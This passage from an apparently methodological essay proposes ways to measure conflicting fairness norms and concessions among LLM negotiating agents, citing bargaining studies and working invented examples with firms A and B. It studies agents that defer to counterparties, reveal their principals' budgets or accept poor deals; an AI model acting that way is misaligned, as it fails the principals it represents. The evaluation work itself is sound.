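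The models ranked allocations much as people did but were stricter about which ones they accepted. They usually accepted a share if they preferred no other pirate's share to their own. When a share met only a weaker standard, people accepted it about half the time, most models did so far less often, and the models with the strongest reasoning abilities almost never did. Every model took a swap more than 80% of the time when it would have left both pirates at least as well off, while people took such swaps less than half the time. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate but left them worse off, although a substantial fraction of people did. Han and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they were applying a fixed decision rule.

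That rule depends on the kind of question, however. Han and colleagues had another model classify the written reasoning of three of the models. When the models had to judge whether their own share was acceptable without seeing the others, they mostly checked whether it was worth at least a quarter of the total. When they had to decide whether to swap, they mostly considered their own gain, unless they already had the share they liked best. Changes of setting, such as replacing the pirates with siblings or refugees, had much less effect. Evaluators should therefore use a question that matches the decision the agent will face, since asking whether an offer is acceptable may bring out a different norm from asking which division is fair.

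A model deciding alone almost never gives value away, so if it does after a counterparty objects, the conversation is a likely cause. But nobody in this experiment asked the models to concede, so the results are not evidence that they would refuse.

### Offers in the ultimatum game

An offer in a game is a less direct measure of what a model thinks is fair, because it also depends on what the other side might refuse. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) studied six models in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects, with both getting nothing after a rejection. The sums ranged from $10 to $10,000. The model played for itself or advised a person, and faced either a person or another AI. Araujo and Uhlig planned to run each combination 100 times but settled on 50 because the answers varied so little.

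The models' bargaining behaviour can be sorted into three modes. In the payoff-maximising mode, a proposer keeps nearly everything and a responder accepts almost any amount. In the human-like mode, a model offers close to an equal split, much like people, who offer a little over 40% on average. In the altruistic mode, a model offers more than half. A single model can switch between modes. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 90% or more of the sum when it played for itself against another AI, but only a few percent on average when it advised a person facing an AI.

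| Model | Average share offered | Average minimum it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

These numbers do not directly measure fairness norms. Many of the models' written explanations described rejection as the main danger and generosity as a way to avoid it. One Mistral answer recommended keeping $1 of $10 for this reason. A low offer may also reflect an estimate of what the responder will accept. An evaluator who wants to find out what a model considers fair should ask before mentioning that the other side can refuse.

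### A fair judge may still bargain selfishly

Even a careful private answer may not predict how a model plays a game. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B on 15 one-off choice tasks of the kind economists use to measure altruism and concern for the environment. The models then played three games about shared resources against scripted partners whose rules they knew. Abels and colleagues estimated, separately from the tasks and the games, how much weight each model put on its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment.

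In the one-off tasks, all three models valued their partner's money about as much as their own, but in every game the estimated weight they gave it fell close to zero. A statistical model fitted to the one-off answers consistently predicted that the players would take less for themselves than they did. Estimates from one game, however, helped predict behaviour in the others.

None of these games involved negotiation, and the scripted partners could not argue. Even so, the result suggests that evaluators should not rely on the neutral-judge answer alone, because an agent may sincerely describe 50/50 as fair and then ask for 65. To catch some of these cases, the evaluator can add a one-shot demand to the questions asked from each seat. The model names the share it would claim for its principal without seeing any message from the other side. If that demand exceeds what the model called fair,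 the evaluator should treat the excess as a bargaining position, not as normative disagreement.

### Turning the answers into a conflict rate

The *conflict rate*, d, is the share of scenarios in which two agents' fairness norms lead to demands that cannot both be met. When each model always gives the same answer, an evaluator can simply count those scenarios. When answers vary, each scenario contributes a probability. Let x be the share that A's agent considers fair for A, and y the share that B's agent considers fair for B. Then, for a surplus of 100:

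d = the sum of P(x) × P(y) over all pairs of answers with x + y > 100

The evaluator averages this figure over all the test scenarios. Requiring an excess of a few points makes sense, because otherwise demands of 51 and 50 would count as a conflict.

Suppose an evaluator asks two models, X and Y, for a fair split between firms A and B. X recommends 70% for A and 30% for B in 90% of its answers, and Y does so in 20%. Otherwise, each recommends 50/50. If the models then bargain for the firms and demand the shares they recommended, their demands conflict only when A's agent favors 70/30 and B's agent favors 50/50. The probability of conflict is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 when X represents A and Y represents B, and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 when they trade places.

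| Pair | d when the first model represents A | d when the second model represents A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and a copy of X | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Y and a copy of Y | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Z and a copy of Z | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| X and Y | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| X and Z | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Y and Z | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

Testing X and Y in only one arrangement would give a badly misleading figure, so every pair should bargain in both. Whenever two models' answers differ, their demands conflict in exactly one of the two arrangements and leave something unclaimed in the other. The average of d over the two arrangements is therefore half the probability that their private answers differ, and it cannot exceed 0.5. If a deployment fixes the roles, the figure for that arrangement is the relevant one, and it can be as high as 1.

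If models also bias their answers toward their own side, the evaluator should calculate a second rate from the demands the models name in each seat. Reporting this rate separately from d shows how much of the conflict comes from fairness norms and how much from advocacy.

### Why self-play can understate the conflict rate

In the invented example, the three self-play figures average 0.14 and the three cross-play figures average 0.28. The self-play average is lower because a model and its copy draw their answers from the same distribution, so they can conflict only as often as the model's own answers vary. A model that always gives the same answer has a d of zero against its copy, however unusual its norm is. When there are two possible answers, the average d for two different models exceeds the average of their self-play rates by half the square of the difference between their probabilities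 of giving a particular answer. For X and Y, the difference is 0.7 and the excess is about 0.25.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of agreement for 16 models. They gave each model 12 open prompts, such as naming a city or a color, 50 times each. When the models had no incentive to match, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time on average, and two different models did so 37% of the time. If answers about fairness varied as much as these, d would be 0.21 in self-play and about 0.32 in cross-play. Naming a city is not a moral judgement, so only the direction of the gap is likely to carry over to fairness.

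The ultimatum-game averages are a more relevant example, although Araujo and Uhlig did not play the models against each other. Each of the six models offers more on average than its own minimum, so each would reach a deal with a copy of itself. But in 10 of the 30 possible pairings of a proposer with a different model as responder, the average offer is below the responder's average minimum. All five other models would reject GPT-5 mini's average offer of 7.5%. These averages cover several stakes and kinds of player, so the count is only a rough illustration. It also measures incompatible demands, which need not come from different ideas of fairness.

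Self-play doesn't always understate conflict. If a model argues for shares based on contribution when it represents A and for equal shares when it represents B, it will clash with its copy every time. An evaluator therefore needs both self-play and cross-play, in which different models bargain with each other. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation test for language models, has a workable design. Each model plays 20 games against a copy of itself. Each pair of different models plays six games in each role assignment, and the models take turns speaking first.

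Cross-play still can't reveal a disagreement about fairness if one of the models gives in. In Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), leading models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with each other 1,440 times in a simulated supply chain, and every negotiation ended in a deal. Gemini 3 Pro took 66.7% of the surplus on average as the buyer, while Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% as the seller. Qwen may have considered those terms fair, or it may have given in. We can't tell which from the deals without knowing what split it privately considered fair.

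### The case that models largely agree about fairness

For today's models, d could plausibly be close to zero. Developers train them on much of the same text and with similar methods, so they may have learned much the same idea of fairness. If so, their easy deals don't hide any disagreement about fairness.

Several results support this view. The three models that Cookson and colleagues tested all gave up equality for a higher total, whether they were dividing heirlooms among siblings or machines among company teams. Han and colleagues found the same ranking of fairness standards across models. *Outraged AI* (2025) describes four models that could punish unequal allocations at a cost to themselves. Their punishment jumped when the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14 and stayed about as high up to 20:10, while people's punishment increased more gradually as splits became more unequal. In the city-and-color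 experiment, different models agreed less often than copies of the same model did, but far more often than people, who gave the same answer only 14% of the time.

However, models that share a tendency to favor the total or to reject inequality can still give different answers in a particular case. The strongest evidence is the list experiment by Hosseini and Khanna, in which GPT-4o and Claude usually chose equality, while Gemini and Llama almost never did. Those models are now old, and newer ones may have converged or moved further apart.

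Two agents that agree on a strict fairness rule may also fail to reach a deal. Han and colleagues point out that when goods are indivisible, there is often no allocation that leaves everyone free of envy. If both agents insist on an envy-free allocation, they may reject every available deal, even though they agree about what is fair and their principals would have accepted several of those deals.

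These four studies of fairness judgements show that models' judgements can differ and that they depend heavily on the question. The most important gap is that none of the studies varied how much work each party had done, and Han and colleagues explicitly leave out norms based on need or merit. The studies therefore do not provide a value of d for disputes between equal shares and shares by contribution, such as the one between firms A and B. An evaluator has to measure d for the models and scenarios being tested.

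### When principals supply the norms

Even if the models agreed about what is fair, their principals might not. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Participants decided whether to redistribute real money between other people, according to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* The meritocratic view was the most common in the Western world, but many countries had substantial support for the libertarian and egalitarian views. Most of the variation between countries came from disagreement about whether inequality caused by luck is fair.

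Such differences can carry over to the agents that people instruct. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly, and depended systematically on who had written the instructions. This is evidence that agents won't necessarily bargain alike just because they use similar models. But the differences could reflect skill at writing instructions as well as views about fairness.

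How closely an agent follows its principal's norm depends on how the principal states it. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 sets of instructions with different priorities, and the priorities they inferred from the models' choices correlated strongly with the intended ones (0.87 to 0.92 in the games). But when the instructions told a model to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment was 0.99 out of 1 in one game and 0.42 in another. When Hosseini and Khanna briefly described the model as someone who cares about equality, GPT-4o produced an equal allocation only about 17% of the time, and the other models hardly ever did. Cookson and colleagues got better results from GPT-4o and Gemini by stating the norm as a mathematical condition and leaving out the word "fair", but Claude continued to favor the total.

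Principals can also raise d through the norms they choose. Suppose a share p of all firms believes in dividing by contribution, the rest believe in equal shares, and agents follow their instructions perfectly. If a firm's view doesn't depend on its position, the chance that A's agent asks for 70 and B's agent asks for 50 is p × (1 − p), which is at most 0.25. But a firm that did most of the work has a reason to favor contribution, and a firm that did less has a reason to favor equal shares. If 80% of firms in A's position and 70% of firms in B's position choose the norm that benefits them, d rises to 0.56, and if all of them do, d is 1. The rate measured with uninstructed models may therefore be far lower than the rate in deployment, so the evaluator should repeat the private questions with each principal's actual instructions.

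## Measuring how and when an agent concedes

Once an evaluator knows what each model privately considers fair, the next step is to measure how far each one moves during the talks. The final deal doesn't show this. Suppose firms A and B settle on 70/30. B's agent may have accepted A's first proposal, or it may have asked for 50 and dropped to 30 as soon as A's agent objected. Or both agents may have moved, with A's agent coming down from 90 to 70 and B's agent from 50 to 30. A's agent gave something up only in the last case.

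The evaluator should keep every offer and reply, and use them to work out each agent's opening demand, the size and timing of each concession, what the agent received in return, and whether it accepted the first offer it got.

### What to record

The opening demand matters because final terms often stay close to it. In the simulated supply chain of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the buyer's first proposed quantity had a correlation of 0.911 with the quantity in the final contract (1 is a perfect linear relationship). The correlation was much weaker when the seller made the first proposal. An evaluator should record who opened and let each agent open half of the talks.

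An agent can also concede before anyone objects. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as a buyer's agent. Before it was trained to negotiate, its average opening offer was 95.6% of the most its principal would pay, and 62% of its opening messages revealed that maximum or stated the budget. Such an agent may seem firm afterwards because it has little room to raise its offer.

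An evaluator can compare concessions across scenarios by dividing each one by a fixed distance. In price negotiations based on Craigslist advertisements, Hua and colleagues set the buyer's target price at 0 and the seller's listed price at 1. The untrained model's first four offers averaged 0.04, 0.35, 0.41 and 0.45, so it conceded almost a third of the distance between its first and second offers and much less after that. The averages don't all cover the same talks, because some ended before a fourth offer. In one negotiation with a listed price of $275 and a target of $209, the model opened at $209 and eventually accepted $275.

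A common formula for the timing of an agent's concessions is tᵏ, the share of its total concession that it has made by time t, where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. An agent with k = 1 concedes at a steady pace. An agent with k = 0.5 has made 71% of its total concession by the halfway point, while one with k = 2 has made only 25%.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, argue that one exponent can't describe an agent that holds firm, moves quickly and then holds firm again. They instead fit an S-shaped curve to the offers and derive a rigidity index from it. The index is close to 1 when an agent does most of its moving in one short burst, and close to 0 when there is no such burst.

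Their results show why an evaluator should also list the offers, which show who conceded, rather than rely on an index alone. In their house sale, the buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would take no less than $225,000. When GPT-4.1-mini played both sides, the buyer's index was 0.008, compared with 0.64 for human buyers, and Shah and colleagues took this as a sign of over-compliance. But that buyer typically opened at $225,000 and bought at that price, so it barely moved and captured the whole surplus. The seller, whose index was a moderate 0.58, gave up all of it. The curve also has four parameters, and these talks lasted about five turns, so there was little data to fit.

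An agent that concedes may receive in return a better term on another issue or a concession from the counterparty. The dispute between firms A and B has a single issue, so only a concession from the counterparty is possible. When B's agent goes from 50 to 45, it receives an equal concession if A's agent then goes from 70 to 65, and nothing if A's agent stays at 70.

An agent that accepts the first offer makes no counter-offers, so its concession count would be zero. The evaluator should record these cases separately. Accepting immediately is not always a failure, since the first offer may match what the agent considers fair.

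### Similar totals from very different offers

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, two language models and a purpose-built statistical agent in the same trading game. Three players each start with 10 chips of every color. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. In the three-color version, each player also has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each of the other two colors. Players take turns proposing a trade, such as four green chips for six red ones, and the other two decide whether to accept. If both accept, one is chosen at random to make the trade. After nine proposals, each player earns the increase in the value of their chips. The players cannot send messages.

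People played only with other people, and the two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both from 2024), each played only with copies of themselves. The model groups started from the same positions as the human groups. The statistical agent, which Qian and colleagues call Bayesian, assigns probabilities to the values the other players might have. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, and after every acceptance or rejection it rules out any values that don't fit that response.

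The main score compares a group's total gain with the most it could have gained if everyone had known all the values and nobody had ended up worse off. The table gives this score for the three-color game, along with two facts about the trades other players accepted.

| Players | Share of the best possible total | Proposer's average gain per accepted trade | Chips offered for each chip requested |
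|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

The totals for people and GPT-4o are too close to tell apart statistically. Yet GPT-4o offered far more chips than it asked for, and it gained little more than a third as much as a person did from an accepted proposal. The other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted these offers. The Bayesian agents asked for much more and were often refused, but they still finished with the highest total.

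Generous and demanding offers can produce the same total gain. Suppose player A values blue chips at $0.20 each, player B values them at $0.90, and both value green chips at $0.50. If A gives B 10 blue chips for 10 green ones, A gains $3 and B gains $4. If A asks for only 4 green chips, A gains nothing and B gains $7. The total is $7 either way because it depends on whether the blue chips reach the player who values them more, not on how the players split the gain.

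A group's total is a poor measure of concession in self-play, because whatever one copy of the model gives away, another receives, and the roles reverse when the next copy proposes. A model that concedes as readily to a more demanding counterparty could lose a lot, although Qian and colleagues never had different types of player bargain with each other.

One remedy is to test every model against the same programmed counterparty, as Zhang and colleagues do in TERMS-Bench. They also split an agent's average share of the surplus into two factors: the share of possible deals it closes and the average share of the surplus it keeps in those deals. An agent that closes every possible deal and keeps 30% has the same average as one that closes half of them and keeps 60%, but reporting both factors lets an evaluator tell them apart.

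Qian and colleagues also examined timing by comparing each trade with later offers. They call it *forced regret* when a player can't take a better offer because of an earlier trade. In one game, a player gave up nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. The next proposal was a ten-for-ten exchange that would have earned the player $2.00, but they had only one red chip left. GPT-4o had high rates of forced regret because it committed its chips early. An agent that concedes early can therefore lose later opportunities as well as value in the trade itself.

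Some of the models' apparent generosity may have been poor arithmetic. Their instructions were not to propose trades that would lose money, but in the two-color game, Gemini's accepted proposals lost it $0.31 on average. People used a screen that calculated what a proposed trade would be worth to them, while the models had to work this out themselves. Not all the models tended to make concessionary offers. About 90% of the offers from two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, exchanged one chip for one other chip. Players couldn't send messages, so GPT-4o's generosity can't have been a response to anything another player said.

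### Scoring the result and the process separately

A good price can come from skilful bargaining or from a generous seller. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a test released in 2026, therefore scores an agent's result separately from the process it followed. In the marketplace task, the agent buys a product and knows the most its principal will pay. The seller's agent can accept less than that, so a deal is always possible, but it opens with a higher price. In the calendar task, the agent arranges a meeting with someone whose preferences are the reverse of its principal's. At least three times are free on both calendars.

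*Outcome optimality* is the share of the available value that the agent secures for its principal. For a buyer:

outcome optimality = (buyer's maximum − price) / (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum)

If a buyer would pay up to 14,000 for a car and the seller would accept 12,000, a price of 13,500 scores 0.25. A price of 14,000 or more scores 0. In the calendar task, the principal's favorite available time scores 1 and the least favorite scores 0.

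*Due diligence* is the share of the agent's decisions that match what a simple programmed advocate would have done in the same situation. The program gathers the relevant information before it acts, opens with a position that favors its principal, and concedes only when it has run out of better options. Taking 0.5 as the dividing line on both scores gives four categories:

| | Due diligence below 0.5 | Due diligence 0.5 or higher |
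|---|---|---|
| **Outcome 0.5 or higher** | Lucky | Robust |
| **Outcome below 0.5** | Negligent | Ineffective |

Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each against Gemini 3 Flash in negotiations of up to ten rounds. The agents almost always booked a meeting or closed a deal. But in the marketplace, every model's outcome scores clustered near zero, so the sellers took nearly all of the surplus. The agents did better in the calendar task. Their average outcome was still below the midpoint, but the models were robust in more than half of the tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash was robust in 90%.

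The four categories show differences between the models that marketplace prices alone would not. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of marketplace tasks, meaning it neither gathered information nor pushed for a better price. The other three models were ineffective in about 90%. They mostly did what the programmed advocate would have done but still left their principals with almost nothing. An evaluator who checked only for counter-offers and a favorable opening would have passed these three.

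Microsoft also tried *defensive prompting*, which tells the agent to consult every available source and push for the best outcome for its user. GPT-5.4 improved the most, by 0.21 in the calendar task and 0.12 in the marketplace, while GPT-4.1 barely changed. Instructions can therefore reduce concessions, but how much depends on the model. Because the marketplace score started near zero, the seller still gets most of the surplus after a gain of 0.12.

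An earlier simulation suggested that agents take the first offer they receive. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), assistant agents ordered restaurant meals and hired contractors for customers, while other agents represented the competing businesses. The assistants chose the first proposal to arrive 60 to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, although Microsoft reported a rate of up to 93%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. Even in the least lopsided case, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third only 13.3%.

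Several leading models chose identical businesses about equally often whether they were listed first, second or third in the search results, so they weren't simply favoring the top result. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the assistants settled for the first acceptable proposal instead of comparing several. The assistants were choosing among sellers, not arguing over how to divide a surplus, so the finding is a reason to record first-offer acceptance in a bargaining test but doesn't show how often agents will do this there.

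The near-zero marketplace scores also depend on how the test works. Hua and colleagues adapted the marketplace for their own experiments and used the same formula, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.804 as the buyer. A low score in one set-up is therefore weak evidence about how a model will bargain elsewhere. In Microsoft's version, the counterparty always made the first proposal, which may matter because final terms can closely follow opening ones. An evaluator should repeat the test with several counterparties and let the agent under test open some of the talks.

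### Whether a concession earned anything

Conceding on one term is good bargaining if it secures something more valuable on another. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) measured such trades turn by turn. Two copies of the open model Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery date, down payment and warranty. Each agent had its own randomly drawn weights for the terms. In some conditions, one or both agents also received a ranked summary of what the other side wanted. Each condition had 100 negotiations.

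The method converts every numerical term to a scale from 0 to 1, and Δ is the change in a term since the agent's previous offer. The first formula measures the *concession toward the counterparty*:

c = the sum of max(0, d × Δ) over the terms the agent thinks matter to the other side

Here d is +1 if the agent believes the other side wants the term higher, and −1 if it believes the other side wants it lower. A second model extracts these beliefs from the agent's written reasoning. Changes that go against the other side's wishes count as zero.

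The second formula measures the agent's *own gain*:

g = the average of sign(θ) × Δ over the agent's own most important terms

θ is the agent's weight on a term, so sign(θ) is +1 if the agent wants the term to be higher and −1 if it wants it lower.

Suppose a seller can set the price between $25,000 and $55,000 and the down payment between 15% and 40%. These are its two most important terms, and it wants both to be high. It believes the buyer wants a lower price, so it cuts the price from $40,000 to $37,000. That is a tenth of the range, so Δ = −0.1 and c = (−1) × (−0.1) = 0.1. If the seller leaves the down payment alone, g = (−0.1 + 0) / 2 = −0.05, and it has conceded without compensation. If the same offer also raises the down payment from 20% to 25%, which is a fifth of the range, then g = (−0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.05. The concession c is still 0.1, but the seller has asked for something in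 return.

When an agent made a concession, its own gain that turn was typically near zero or negative. Sellers gave way more often than buyers. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the car model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return.

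The agents conceded even when they understood the other side well. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, its reasoning usually identified them correctly, but it was the buyer who got a better deal. On a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is an agent's ideal deal, the buyer's average rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The seller seems to have used the information to work out what to give the buyer. The final price also depended far more on the first price either side named than on how much either agent cared about price.

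Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. Sellers again conceded without compensation, and buyers again did better when sellers were told what the buyers wanted. But Qwen buyers tended to resist what they thought the seller wanted, while DeepSeek buyers tended to go along with it.

Requiring agents to plan a trade did not solve the problem. In another experiment, each agent had to name one thing to give and one to demand before every offer, but the deals were no more efficient. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the share of talks without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. In one of these talks, the buyer offered a larger down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by offering accessories in exchange for cutting the allowance to $5,000. Each proposal made sense by itself, but the agents did not respond to each other's proposed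 trades.

These formulas have three weaknesses. First, own gain counts each important term equally. In the example, suppose the seller's weight is 0.6 on price and 0.2 on the down payment. Its utility changes by 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.2 = −0.02, so the trade leaves it worse off even though g is positive. Since the evaluator sets the weights, it is better to calculate the change in utility as well.

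Second, the formula uses only one agent's offer at a time. If the seller cuts its price and the buyer responds with a concession in the next turn, the seller's move still counts as uncompensated. The problem is most serious when there is only one issue, as in the dispute between firms A and B, because any concession then lowers the agent's own share and g is always negative. In such a case, the evaluator should compare each concession with the counterparty's next move.

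Third, the prompt encouraged concessions. It told both agents that "Making a deal is important!" and that any deal above their reservation value was better than none. Some concessions may therefore reflect these instructions rather than a habit of conceding. An evaluator should leave such lines out, or run the test with and without them.

### Adding the fairness norm to the record

The chip game, SocialReasoning-Bench and the car sale all measure value that an agent failed to secure, but not what division the agent considered fair. Under outcome optimality, an agent that believes in equal shares and gets half of the surplus scores 0.5, and one that believes the seller deserves more would score lower even if it got the share it considered fair. The due diligence score would also penalize an agent for opening with a price it thought was fair, because the programmed advocate opens with one that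 favors its principal.

Inferring a fairness norm from the offers is also unreliable. Qian and colleagues interpret people's roughly one-for-one trades as a sign of fairness, but trading equal numbers of chips doesn't mean gaining equally, and the players could not see how much the others valued each chip. When people described their strategies afterwards, they mentioned maximising profit twice as often as collaboration (112 responses against 56). In the car sale, the weights specify what each agent wants, not what it would consider fair to both sides.

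The evaluator therefore has to add the share that each model named as fair before the talks. Let n be that share, o the agent's opening demand and s the share it finally accepted. Its total concession then has two parts:

o − s = (o − n) + (n − s)

The first part, o − n, is bargaining room, the amount by which the agent's opening demand exceeded what it considered fair. The second part, n − s, is the shortfall from its own fairness norm. Only the shortfall can hide a disagreement about fairness. The table shows three ways B's agent could end up with 30.

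| What B's agent does | Fair share (n) | Opening demand (o) | Total concession (o − s) | Bargaining room (o − n) | Shortfall (n − s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens at its fair share, then yields | 50 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Opens high, then settles for its fair share | 30 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Asks for less than its fair share from the start | 50 | 30 | 0 | −20 | 20 |

Without n, the first two agents look identical, although only the first accepted a division it considered unfair. The third agent appears not to have conceded, but its shortfall is as large as the first agent's.

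Adding up how far each agent's share falls short of what it considers fair shows how much disagreement a deal has covered up. If the deal divides the whole 100, this total always equals the amount by which the agents' fair shares exceed 100. If A's agent considers 70 fair and B's agent considers 50 fair, the total is 20. B's agent bears all of it at 70/30, each agent bears 10 at 60/40, and A's agent bears all of it at 50/50. Finding out whether an agent accepted its shortfall because of pressure, a good argument or poor bargaining requires a separate test.

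The evaluator can use the same record to estimate the *concession probability*, q, the chance that an agent gives way when demands conflict. The evaluator takes only the talks in which the two fair shares add up to more than 100, including those that ended without a deal, and calculates the fraction in which the agent accepted less than its own fair share. If B's agent did so in 150 of 200 such talks, q is 0.75. As with the conflict rate, it makes sense to ignore differences of a point or two.

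This calculation is harder when a model's private answers vary, because the evaluator can't tell which norm it held in a particular negotiation. The evaluator can ask the model at the start of each negotiation, in a message the counterparty can't see. But stating a figure may make the model more likely to defend it, so the evaluator should run a second set of negotiations without the question and check whether the deals differ.

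In the control with swapped norms, A's agent considers 50 fair and B's agent considers 30 fair. This helps to separate concessions over fairness from a general tendency to concede. An agent that still ends up below its own fair share in these talks would probably have conceded whether or not the norms clashed.

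## Telling capitulation apart from persuasion, compromise and poor bargaining

Suppose the record shows that B's agent considered 50 fair, asked for 50 and settled for 30. The shortfall of 20 has at least four possible explanations. The agent may have deferred to the other speaker. A good argument may have convinced it that 30 was fair. It may have traded the 20 for something else firm B wanted. Or it may have bargained badly, for instance by misjudging what the deal was worth.

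The reason for the concession affects what happens when firm B tells its agent to hold out. Only deference leaves a hidden conflict that this instruction alone would bring back. An agent that deferred still considers 50 fair, so once it stops deferring, the demands of 70 and 50 conflict again. If a good argument changed the agent's view, the same argument will probably work next time, provided that firm B's instructions let the agent consider it. An agent that made a worthwhile trade has good reason to make it again. An agent that miscalculated doesn't know it gave anything up, so telling it to hold out won't correct the mistake.

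### Four tests

Each test replays the negotiation with one thing changed. The evaluator scripts the counterparty's messages so that everything else stays the same, and runs each version about 100 times.

To test for deference, the evaluator removes every reason and offer from the counterparty's messages and leaves only the demand. This test needs a control, because models sometimes change an answer just because they are asked again. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, used two such controls with teams of ten copies of a small model answering hard mathematics and science questions. In the main condition, the agents revised their answers after reading those of other agents, and adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. In one control, they saw only their own earlier answer. In the other, they read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra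 text alone changes answers. In a bargaining test, the evaluator can ask B's agent to restate its proposal without showing it any reply from A. The effect of pressure is the difference between the concession rates with the demand and without any reply.

To test for persuasion, the evaluator starts a fresh conversation, shows the model the counterparty's argument as an unsigned paragraph without the demand, and asks which split is fair. If the model's answer moves toward the counterparty's figure, the argument itself is at least somewhat persuasive.

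*Who Convinced Whom* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) separated arguments from bare answers in a similar way. Three copies of a model answered 2,400 questions, a third of them about values and moral judgement, and then read each other's responses. Seeing only another copy's answer multiplied the reader's odds of preferring that answer to its own by about 1.8 on average, while seeing only the reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. On the questions about values, reasoning accounted for 66 to 70% of the combined effect in all three models tested. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that a model that yields after receiving an argument was merely being agreeable.

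But a bad argument can also sway a model. To test for this, the evaluator can add a version that replaces the argument with a bad one of the same length, such as the claim that A deserves more because its name comes first in the alphabet. An agent that yields to this just as often isn't judging arguments on their merits. The evaluator should also avoid describing the neutral source. Batra and colleagues found that a stated record of good or poor answers shifted the models' preferences, and that a professor with a poor record had less influence than a source with no description.

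To test whether a concession was a deliberate trade, the evaluator works out what the agent received in return, at its principal's valuation, and then replays the talks without that item. An agent that was trading should go back to its original demand. In a dispute over a single issue, the evaluator instead scripts the counterparty to refuse to move. An agent that meets the counterparty halfway only when the counterparty moves is compromising rather than capitulating.

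The last test is to question the agent after the deal, in a message that the counterparty can't see. The evaluator asks which division is fair, in the same words as before the talks, and how much the principal receives under the deal. An agent that deferred will name its original figure and know that the deal falls short of it. An agent that bargained badly may name the same figure but think that the deal meets it, or fail to see that a better deal was available.

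Even capable models may well bargain poorly. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), a study of three bargaining games played by leading models, challenges the assumption that better general reasoning makes models negotiate rationally. Shah and colleagues found that models tended to anchor at one end of the range of possible deals regardless of how much leverage they had. Such a model may accept bad terms even when no one presses it.

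| Test | Deference | Good argument | Deliberate trade | Poor bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand without reasons | Concedes | Holds | Holds | Concedes about as often with no demand |
| Same argument, neutral source | Fair share stays the same | Fair share moves | Fair share stays the same | Fair share stays the same |
| Compensation removed | Concedes | Concedes | Holds | Concedes |
| Private question after the deal | Names its original fair share and knows it got less | Names the new share | Names its original fair share and counts the compensation toward it | Names its original fair share but misjudges the deal |

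An agent may also yield to avoid ending up with nothing. The disagreement about fairness still remains, and a firm instruction could bring it back into the open, but sycophancy didn't cause the concession. To rule this out, the evaluator can privately tell B's agent that A would take an equal split rather than lose the deal. B's agent then no longer needs to give way to save the deal.

A concession can also have several causes, and their effects may not simply add up. In one of the three models that Batra and colleagues tested, the separate effects of the answer and the reasoning added up to less than their combined effect, and in another they added up to more. An evaluator should therefore report the result of each test instead of trying to assign each cause a percentage of the concession.

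### The four tests applied to firms A and B

In this invented version of the dispute, A's agent sends one message containing several things that could lead B's agent to concede. B's agent first proposes a 50/50 split. A's agent replies that 70/30 is right, because A did 70% of the work and no firm would take on the larger part of a project without earning extra. It adds that A will handle the final paperwork. B's agent accepts in 84 of 100 runs. Before the talks, B's agent had named 50 as B's fair share in 90 of 100 private answers and 30 in the other 10.

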